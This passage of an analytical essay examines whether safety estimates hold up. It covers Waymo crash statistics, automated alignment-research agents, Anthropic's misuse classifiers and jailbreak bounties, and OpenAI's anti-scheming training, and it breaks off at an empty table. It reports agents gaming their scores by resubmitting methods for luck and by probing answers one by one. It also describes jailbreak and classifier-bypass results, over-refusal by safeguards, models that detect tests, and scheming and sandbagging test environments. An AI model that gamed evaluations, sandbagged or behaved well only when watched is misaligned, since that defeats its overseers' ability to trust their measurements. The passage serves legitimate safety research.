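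The mix of cities can also change the overall reduction, even if the cars drive just as well as before. In the June 2026 edition, the reduction is 90% in San Francisco, 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles. Waymo's own crash rates in these cities are fairly close, between 0.56 and 0.86 per million miles. The human benchmarks vary much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix and 2.49 in Los Angeles to 6.71 in San Francisco.

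San Francisco therefore accounts for about 30% of the miles but 59% of the injury crashes that Waymo says it has avoided. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction is about 73%. If Waymo grows mostly in cities like Los Angeles, the published reduction will fall even if the cars drive as well as they do now.

### Objections to the estimate

Waymo's employees do the analysis, and the company has an obvious interest in the result. It also decides which comparisons to display. In its first study, the reduction in police-reported crashes was 57%, much less than the reduction in injury crashes. In June 2025 Waymo removed police-reported crashes from its main page because, it said, California's police records miss many collisions without injuries. This is a reasonable argument, and the figures can still be downloaded, but the change removed a less flattering result from the main page.

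Outsiders can check most of the Waymo estimate, which they could not do with NHTSA's Tesla estimate until a lawsuit forced the release of the data. Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, and it publishes a list showing how it classified each one. Two outside readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, prompted some of the changes in October 2024. The calculation still depends on Waymo for mileage, the kind of data that was missing in Tesla's case. However, Waymo operates every car itself, so it does not have to reconstruct when an owner installed an update.

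Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The published comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Because the benchmark comes from the same cities, these limits don't make the estimate wrong for them, but site selection bias means it may not apply elsewhere. The 87% reduction in Atlanta is mildly encouraging, although it is based on only seven injury crashes.

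Some of the benefit might come from the vehicle, because Waymo's cars are newer than the average car on the road, and newer cars have better brakes and safety equipment. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, allowed for this. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. By these figures, the newer human-driven cars had roughly a fifth fewer claims than average. Lowering the benchmark for injury crashes by a fifth would change Waymo's reduction in those crashes from 82% to about 78%.

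The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which is appropriate for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces an average mile of local driving. A comparison with this benchmark does not show that a Waymo car is safer than a sober professional taxi driver, and Waymo says no public data exist for that comparison.

Waymo's cars have still driven too few miles to show much about their effect on deaths. Americans have a little more than one road death per 100 million miles, so even human drivers would have had only a handful of fatal crashes over Waymo's total distance. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, which it combines with serious injuries. The June 2026 edition reports a 95% reduction in this combined category, with three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

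The reduction was 90% in Waymo's edition for September 2025, whose figures implied three such crashes. It has since risen to 95% because Waymo has driven another 144 million miles without recording a fourth. Human drivers would have had about 28 over that distance, and a difference that large would be very unlikely by luck. But Waymo counts a crash in this category only after a police report confirms its severity, and lists the severity as unknown until then. Some recent crashes may still be missing, so the 95% could fall when the reports arrive.

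These figures count only crashes involving a Waymo car, so they miss other harms. For example, they would not include a patient who died because a stationary robotaxi held up an ambulance.

### Why the estimate has held

Waymo's reduction is large compared with the likely errors. Correcting for the age of the cars lowers it by about 4 points, and removing both adjustments to the benchmark lowers it by about 16 points. A first estimate of a 15% reduction could disappear under corrections of this size.

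The results for different types of crash also make it unlikely that a faulty benchmark explains the benefit. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404, a reduction of 96%. For rear-end collisions the numbers were 88 and 169, a 48% reduction. If the benchmark were too high across the board, the reduction should be similar for every type. The pattern makes sense for a car that obeys traffic signals and watches in all directions but can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind.

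Several causes of shrinkage in the earlier cases hardly apply to Waymo. It counts the whole fleet from the first driverless mile, so it has not picked out cars or streets with an unlucky record, as British police did when they installed speed cameras. Waymo also runs the software in all its cars itself, so it does not depend on thousands of staff who might only tick the boxes, as surgical checklists did. Its cars have no driver who could get used to a warning and start ignoring it. Other road users could still adapt, for example by cutting in front of cars they expect to give way, but the quarterly figures show no sign of this so far.

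The figure's stability does not prove that the first estimate was right, because Waymo has kept changing the software and hardware. The cars of 2023 may have been less safe than the 85% suggested, with later improvements making up the difference. Three or four crashes are too few to tell. A good record with one version also does not guarantee a good record with the next, which is a reason to publish quarterly results alongside the total. Waymo says it could look at shorter periods as its mileage grows, and it plans to report freeway crashes separately once it has driven far enough for a statistical comparison.

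## Alignment methods found by automated researchers

Waymo's estimate covers its whole fleet, so nobody could have inflated it by picking the best cars. Developers who want to make an AI model safer, however, usually try many training methods, score each one and keep the best. Because of the winner's curse, that method's score is likely to overstate its benefit. The method may also suit the particular model and test questions they used, and do little on others.

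Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published two studies in 2026 in which AI agents invented and tested alignment methods. These methods are meant to make AI models behave as their developers intend. An agent is a model that can plan, write code and run experiments for hours without a person directing each step.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may eventually have to supervise AI models more capable than they are. Researchers imitate this situation by having a weak model teach a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small, freely available Qwen models: a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and a student with 4 billion. The task was to pick the better of two chat responses. The teacher labelled the training examples, making many mistakes, and the student learned from those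 labels.

The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it had learned from correct labels. If the student reaches 65% after learning from the teacher, it has recovered 5 of the 20 points, or 0.25 of the gap.

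Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, shared its findings with the others in a forum, and sent its predictions to a server that returned a score. Their best method scored 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000.

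The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, where the model has to judge whether a solution is correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human result. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student model's judgement before training, which was much weaker for code.

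### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which they describe as "within the noise floor". They give no confidence interval, so the method may do nothing for Sonnet 4 or may help a little. The scores on the small models are shares of the performance gap, so the 0.5-point change can't be compared directly with them.

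The method tested on Sonnet 4 had scored 0.78 on the small models, according to the full paper. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reports that the best method was tested, but a different method had scored 0.97. The paper reports no test of that method on Sonnet 4.

The 0.78 method corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. The untrained strong model compares the two responses under several wordings of the question. The method then estimates how reliable the teacher is on examples of that kind, combines the teacher's label with the strong model's preference to make a new label, trains the student, and repeats the process with the trained student's preferences. On Sonnet 4's data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect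 that they elicited those preferences badly, since they tried only a forced choice between the letters A and B.

Anthropic cautions that it tested a single idea with a simple scoring method, and that the result may reflect the limits of an early trial. It also acknowledges that the agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and datasets they are given.

### How much luck the best score contains

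Some of any winning score is luck, and a short calculation gives the expected amount. Suppose a team tests K methods whose true effects have variance s². Each measurement adds an independent error with variance e², so the measured effects have variance σ² = s² + e². Let h² = s²/σ², the share of the measured variance due to real differences between methods.

This h² corresponds to w in the calculation for accident sites. It is the share of a method's lead over the others that is, on average, real.

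Let κ be the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the measured effects are normally distributed, the best of them will be σκ above the average. Its true effect will be only h²σκ above the average, so the expected overstatement is:

σκ − h²σκ = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

With h² = 0.5, σ = 4 points and K = 10, κ is about 1.54. The best-scoring method appears about 6 points better than the average one but is really about 3 points better.

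| Methods tested | κ | Overstatement if h² = 0.5 and σ = 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 points |
| 150 | 2.65 | 5.3 points |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of methods and depends more on the number of test questions. In the example, real differences and error each have a variance of 8. Four times as many questions would cut the error variance to 2, which makes σ about 3.2 and h² 0.8. The best of ten methods would then appear 4.9 points better than average and really be 3.9 points better. The team would report a smaller gain than before but would have chosen a better method.

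Hu and Tang (2026) prove a version of this formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* for methods that the team compares with the same existing system. If that system happened to do badly on the test questions, every method looks better by the same amount. This shared error doesn't affect which method wins, and it averages out to zero as long as the questions are new.

### Loops that overstate their own progress

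Hu and Tang tested how large the overstatement becomes when a model repeatedly improves its own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions. The program scored them on the same set of 16, 64 or 256 questions every round and adopted the best version if it beat the current one. A separate set of 600 questions, which did not influence the choice, gave a better measure of accuracy.

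The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they need, sorting messages from bank customers, and solving school math problems. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the separate set, and with 256 questions it was 1 to 5 points higher. Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and design before these runs, so they could not have chosen the comparison after seeing the results.

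A loop can appear to make steady progress when it is making none. When a newer Qwen model started with instructions that were already good, runs with 16 questions showed average gains of 12.5 points on sorting questions and 14.1 on bank messages. On separate questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points for sorting questions and did not change for bank messages. These averages come from only four runs per task, but four more runs of each also showed a large overstatement.

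The same thing happened with GEPA, a published tool that improves instructions automatically. When it chose instructions using 16 questions, its scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on the task of sorting questions, but the real gain was 19.2. On bank messages, they implied a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this does not undermine them. But a user who reads only the tool's running score will overestimate the gain.

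To check the theory, Hu and Tang looked at 72 rewrites the loops had adopted in the first round. They extended the formula to account for loops adopting only rewrites that seem to be improvements. With 16 questions, the formula predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the actual figure was 9.1. The match was much worse for individual tasks. For bank messages, the prediction was 7.0 points and the actual figure was 12.9, based on at most six rewrites.

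In later rounds, each newly adopted rewrite added less overstatement than the formula predicts. A likely reason is that the current version had been lucky on the same questions, and a new version had to beat its score. Stricter rules for adopting a rewrite did not improve the final results, but using more questions sometimes did. With 256 questions instead of 16, the smallest model's real gain on sorting questions rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On the mathematics problems, using more questions made no clear difference.

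### Luck or a narrow fit?

In the formula, a method's true effect is its average effect on the same model over an unlimited supply of similar questions. With enough questions, h² approaches 1 and the overstatement disappears. But even if a method's effect on a small Qwen model's choice between chat responses were measured perfectly, the method could still do nothing for Sonnet 4. That failure would be closer to site selection bias than to the winner's curse.

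Both problems probably affected the April result. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could choose methods using the same test questions that were used to score them. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model many times with different random seeds (numbers that determine the chance elements of training), kept the version that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out correct answers by changing their answer to one test question at a time and checking whether the score rose.

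Luck can't explain most of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97. If the best method had mainly been lucky on the chat questions, it would have been unlikely to score 0.94 on mathematics, though the researchers adjusted its settings for mathematics, which may have raised that score a little.

The 0.47 on coding more likely reflects a real difference between tasks. Testing more chat questions would have measured the method's effect on chat more precisely, but would not have shown that it recovers only half as much of the gap on code.

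Some of the agents' other methods exploited accidental patterns in the data. The coding questions contained solutions written by several AI models, and an agent worked out how to group the solutions by model and found which groups were more often correct. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

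Wen and colleagues set aside harder or different questions to catch methods that worked only on familiar ones. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on the set-aside questions, presumably because these contained the same patterns. The researchers therefore recommend searching on several datasets at once and testing the resulting methods on entirely new ones.

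### What changed in the August study

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed much of this advice. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

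For each failure, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks, or sets of test questions, at once. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero.

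A team of agents that worked on a single benchmark for hidden instructions closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks, the team's method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so it made the model worse on the second. The method closed 69.4% on another benchmark, so it sometimes transferred, but nobody could have predicted where from the original score.

In the other experiment, three teams each worked on a different benchmark for jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. In the three teams, the typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's winner on three benchmarks it had not seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a 0-to-1 scale. Luck is very unlikely to explain gains of 69% or 79%, so these methods must have suited one benchmark without making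 the model much safer in general.

The August agents also submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they could not find the correct answers one by one. Another model checked each method's code before the code ran and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

After the runs, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping to score higher by chance, which exploits the winner's curse. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result.

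The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of roughly 150 methods biases these figures upwards, but the bias is probably modest for the larger gains. Each benchmark has about 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, or 7% of the remaining gap. Averaging four benchmarks reduces this to about 3.5% of the gap. If all 150 methods were equally good, luck would then put the best only about 9 percentage points above the average. This estimate is rough because the geometric mean can magnify errors when one benchmark improves very little, but luck of that size cannot account for closing 82% of the gap on deception.

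The agents' winning methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which the humans made proposals. That comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas.

The benchmark that the researchers hid from the agents throughout is a better check. On all ten failures, the method that scored highest during the search also beat the untrained model on this benchmark. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose one of the leading methods, and the gains persisted when they retrained larger models with it, up to 4.7 times the original size. In several cases the larger model also came from a different developer, so the methods did not depend on one family of models.

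They also used Petri, an automated audit in which an AI model invents scenarios, holds a conversation with the tested model and scores its worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Nobody had used Petri to choose the methods, and they improved the audit score for almost every failure and length of conversation.

The audit also suggests that a top rank in the search was a poor guide to how a method would do in the audit. On deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, the winner 5.7 and a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4. Some of the winner's lead in the search may have been luck, or the benchmarks may have stopped measuring anything that mattered in the audit. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of two failures, which is too few to tell these explanations apart.

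The training also made models worse at following instructions, which the study's safeguards mostly missed. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But their instruction-following test had 200 questions, so it could detect only drops of at least about 11 to 13 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten winning methods, and five of them fell by 9.5 to 12 points. No single drop was significant, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

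### 65% against 72%

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent, a slightly less capable model called Claude Sonnet 5, tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution closed 65% of the gap between the early version's audit score and a perfect one, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

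This result doesn't necessarily reverse the disappointing one on Sonnet 4, because the two experiments tested different things. In April, the researchers took a method from a pair of small models and applied it to a large one. In August, the agent searched on the large model itself, so its solution did not have to transfer. The August result shows that an automated search can work on a production-scale model, but not that methods found on small models will work there. The best evidence for that is the tests on moderately larger open models.

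The agent's task was also narrower. It could create training examples but not invent new training methods, and it had to reduce all ten failures together. Its winning solution used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. However, the production procedure also has to address many other problems, so the released model may be safer in ways the audit did not measure.

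The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because the agent chose its best solution using the same Petri audit that produced the figure. The study doesn't report the values needed for the formula, but with those from the example above, the best of 50 solutions would be overstated by about 4.5 points. The true figure would then be about 60%, and the gap to the released model would be about 12 points instead of 7. That would still be a large improvement on the early version.

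An audit score can also rise because a model refuses every request, or because it recognises the audit and behaves well only while it lasts. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected solutions that made the model refuse more harmless requests or show more signs of knowing it was being tested. In a similar week-long search on an open model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48% on the combined safety score but refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable attempt reached 21.6%. Without the check on refusals, the researchers would have reported more than twice the improvement and produced a less useful model.

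Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Such training could make even a correctly measured effect fade.

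## Anthropic's misuse classifiers: volunteer testers, a public test and live traffic

The alignment methods in those studies change the model itself. Anthropic also uses separate AI models to screen what users ask and what Claude answers. These Constitutional Classifiers are mainly meant to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published results for them from the first prototype to everyday use.

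The results cover how well the classifiers resist misuse and how often they block harmless requests. A classifier gives each exchange a score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold stops more weapons questions but also more chemistry homework questions, so a figure for resistance means little without knowing how often the same version blocks harmless requests.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of rules describing permitted and forbidden content. The rules permit explaining school chemistry, for example, but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. The researchers had an AI model write example requests and answers of both kinds, then trained the classifiers to tell them apart. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it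 and can stop it partway.

### The prototype and its invited testers

Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants to attack the prototype, based on their experience, free time and ethical judgement. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months they tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that this took 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

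The testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly every question in a subject. Sharma and colleagues consider this the most dangerous kind of jailbreak, because someone without scientific training would need help with many steps and could not work out the missing ones alone.

None of the 113 reports included answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nine reports included answers to more than six questions by that standard. When answers had to match the unprotected model's detail, no report included answers to more than five. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his blog that he was disappointed with the target of all ten questions, since an approach that works on some of them would still show a worrying gap.

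One reported jailbreak seemed universal at first, but it relied on a software error that let through up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a real attacker could exploit a failure in any part of the system.

Testers found no universal jailbreak of the prototype in 4,720 hours, but one could still exist. When something has not happened in n hours, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on its rate at about 3/n, so the result is compatible with one universal jailbreak for every 1,600 hours of effort. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a released product.

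### The public test of February 2025

Sharma and colleagues then built a revised version. They greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model to reduce the cost. In an automated test on about 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the revised classifiers.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of its classifiers that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it over more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with an approach that Anthropic considered borderline. The four received $55,000 in total.

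The public test and the prototype test differed in almost every way that matters, so the change from no universal jailbreaks to one does not by itself show that an early result shrank.

| | Prototype test | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Four kinds of weapon | Chemical weapons |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to anyone |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
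| Feedback | Usually one retry after grading | Automatic grading on demand |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Participants were also counted differently in the two tests. In Anthropic's chart, 339 is also the number of people who passed the first question, so others may have tried and failed. The difference in prize money is smaller than it seems, since both tests offered five-figure prizes.

Even if the tests had been identical, the difference between zero universal jailbreaks and one would be too small to show a decline. If an hour of effort was equally likely to produce a universal jailbreak in either test, there was a 44% chance that the single success would come in the public test, because that test had 44% of the total hours.

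Sharma and colleagues made a more direct comparison by replaying a tenth of the prototype testers' queries. The prototype let through about 0.5% of them, and the revised classifiers let through fewer. This comparison favours the revised classifiers, because the testers had shaped their queries to get past the prototype. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had aimed these queries at the revised classifiers.

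The classifiers' effectiveness may really have declined during the public test. Anthropic did not change them during the week, and they held for five days, then failed four times over the next two. Participants probably learned from their failed attempts, although the prizes announced on the third day may also have drawn more effort. In everyday use, the company could respond by updating the classifiers and investigating users who set them off repeatedly.

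### Refusals went down

The refusal rate started out very bad and improved, whereas early results usually look better than later ones. The last row shows the classifiers' successor, a 2026 redesign. Anthropic measured it on live traffic by having it score real exchanges without blocking any.

| Version | Refusal rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | about 44% | Claude.ai traffic |
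| Revised, same subjects as the prototype | about 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic |
| Revised, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points above Claude alone | 5,000 sampled conversations |
| Earlier design in everyday use | 0.073% | Queries in the first week |
| 2026 successor | 0.050% | Queries in December 2025 |

An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 conversations. Anthropic describes the increase as not statistically significant, but classifiers can only add refusals, so the true increase is almost certainly above zero. If the classifiers caused all 19 refusals, a rough 95% confidence interval for the increase is 0.23 to 0.59 points.

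Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the successor's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Much of that drop may come from counting queries instead of conversations. The 0.38% is a share of conversations and the 0.05% is a share of queries, and a conversation with one blocked query may contain ten others that went through. Compared with the earlier design's 0.073% in everyday use, the drop is about a third.

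The fall from 44% to below 2% is far too large for such details to explain. Anthropic's engineers were working to lower the refusal rate between stages, just as Waymo's were working on its software. Ordinary users also don't try to get blocked, so a large sample of last month's traffic is a good guide to next month's, as long as the model and the rules stay the same.

Refusals rose again when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards it described as stricter than ideal. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined the company, called them "a little too trigger-happy", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules and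 retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its own tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the other model.

The false-positive rate can also fall because the company changes what it forbids. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes part of the improvement to a new policy that lets users search for software vulnerabilities.

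An average over all traffic can hide a much higher refusal rate among people whose work is close to the forbidden subjects. A rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000, but a toxicologist may get many refusals in one afternoon. *BioFirewall* (2026), an independent study, gave several models 200 biological sequences to screen, half harmless and half standing in for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to process 37 of the 100 harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18. The study does not separate refusals by the model from blocks by a classifier, and few users do this kind of task.

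### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier design had gaps because it judged requests and answers separately. They tested three replacements that judge each answer together with its request. In the final one, a detector that uses very little compute reads Claude's internal activity as Claude writes and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a stronger classifier. This design adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the revised 2025 version.

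Paid testers attacked all four systems. Cunningham and colleagues counted an approach as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The rough 95% intervals below are calculated from their counts.

| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
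| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Final successor | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The fall from 18.7 to 5.1 vulnerabilities per million queries suggests that resistance grew, but the counts are small. The successor had one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, and the earlier design's rate would have produced only about four. If the two systems were equally hard to beat, chance alone would produce a gap this favourable to the successor about 15% of the time.

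Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two systems. It raised the top reward to $35,000, gave testers practice questions with marking schemes, and replaced four of the eight questions. Those changes probably helped the attackers. It also stopped charging testers' queries against a limited credit, which may have encouraged more casual attempts and so lowered the rate per query.

Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the earlier design worked on all eight questions, and testers needed an average of 27 hours to find them. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final successor without finding a vulnerability that worked on all eight. By the same rule of thumb, that result is compatible with one such vulnerability for every 580 hours, so the test can't show that the successor is harder to break than the prototype.

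The results for the two-stage version show most clearly the risk of relying on such tests. No tester in the bounty programme found an approach that got the system to answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with considerable effort and automated tools. These experts succeeded because they were better equipped than the programme's testers, not because the system had become weaker.

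### Opponents who choose their attempts

The average over ordinary traffic was the right measure of the brake light's benefit, because drivers don't look for situations in which the light fails. The only difficulty was estimating that average. People who want to misuse an AI model look for whatever the classifiers miss, and once they find it they can use it again or pass it on.

In the automated test of the revised version, about 440 of 10,000 attempts (4.4%) worked. An attacker who knows which attempts worked will succeed far more often than 4.4% of the time, and other attackers can keep trying. However, Sharma and colleagues found that no single type of disguise in the test worked on all ten questions, which is some reassurance about universal jailbreaks.

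Sharma and colleagues also offer a more optimistic calculation. Their best tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, counting all of that person's reports together. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent, but an approach that gets past a classifier once will often do so again, and a universal jailbreak by definition works nearly every time. They present the model as an illustration and list independence among its simplifications.

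There are two better reasons to think that the tests exaggerate the danger. An untrained person can't easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one, whereas participants in the public test got feedback from a grader. Some methods of getting past the classifiers also make the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% with one such method and 32% with another. Cunningham and colleagues take little comfort from this, because the variation suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

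A large volume of ordinary traffic does not help measure how well the classifiers resist attacks. If one exchange in a million is a serious attempt at misuse, blocking all of these attempts instead of none changes the overall refusal rate by 0.0001 percentage points. Anthropic could therefore measure a refusal rate of 0.05% precisely without learning whether the classifiers stop any capable attackers. Volunteer bias adds to the problem because the attackers who matter most are unlikely to apply to a programme that selects for ethical judgement.

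### Resistance in everyday use

Most of the public evidence on resistance in everyday use comes from Anthropic. One of its risk reports has a section on how available universal jailbreaks are and how the company fixes them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) recounts a case from May in which the classifiers flagged a request for help with risky virus research. After Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models.

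Cases like this confirm that real opponents adapt, but Anthropic can't calculate a success rate from them because it can count only the attempts it notices. Attempts that succeed unnoticed are missing from both the count of successes and the total.

Outsiders have also found weaknesses after release. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* reports that Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable after Amazon found a way around its cybersecurity protections.

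A classifier also offers no protection when it is switched off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months, according to the company's own risk report. Tests of the classifiers could not have revealed this, because the testers attacked systems in which the classifiers were running. Similarly, in the Kenyan teacher contracts, a good result from one organisation did not guarantee that another would deliver the same programme.

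The most recent test suggests that human bounty hunters had missed some weaknesses. An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated attack system with the people who tested the company's biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Both were tested on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers from everyday use. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had run for weeks or months.

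The update only compares the automated system with people, so readers cannot tell how much dangerous detail either extracted. Both attacked the same classifiers, so the comparison does not show that the classifiers got worse. But if a better attacker can beat the best human result within two days, that result was never a good estimate of the worst case. Anthropic says in the same document that it cannot promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

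## OpenAI's anti-scheming training and a quiet period in limited use

Anthropic's classifiers score a message the same way whether a paid tester or a criminal sends it. A general-purpose AI model may be less consistent, because it can often detect when it is being tested. If it behaves better in tests than elsewhere, a safety measure can look more effective than it will be in use, even with a large sample and a proper control group.

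This problem complicates an otherwise impressive result from September 2025. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had trained models not to scheme, which means pretending to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing others.

### Covert actions before and after training

Researchers can't observe a model's aims directly, so they counted covert actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information", which excludes honest mistakes. Covert actions are an imperfect measure of scheming, because a model may hide a failed task without any larger plan, and a scheming model may do nothing covert during a test while it waits for a better opportunity.

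The researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of written rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception and require the model to report violations. If the model is unsure whether an action breaks the rules, it must assume it does. OpenAI preferred this method to simply training against visible deception because that might teach a model to deceive more carefully, and a model that hides its scheming looks the same from the outside as one that has stopped.

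The researchers measured the effect with 26 evaluations containing more than 180 environments, or simulated situations. People who had not built the training tasks made these environments using different methods, so the models could not do well just by remembering their training. A follow-up from OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), describes several of the environments. In one, the model records measurements that exceed a limit and is under pressure to falsify the log. In another, it gets an impossible coding task, and the researchers check whether it claims to have finished. In a third, the model can discover that it will lose some of its abilities if it scores high on a knowledge test, and the researchers check whether it gives wrong answers on purpose.

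| Test | Before training | After training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
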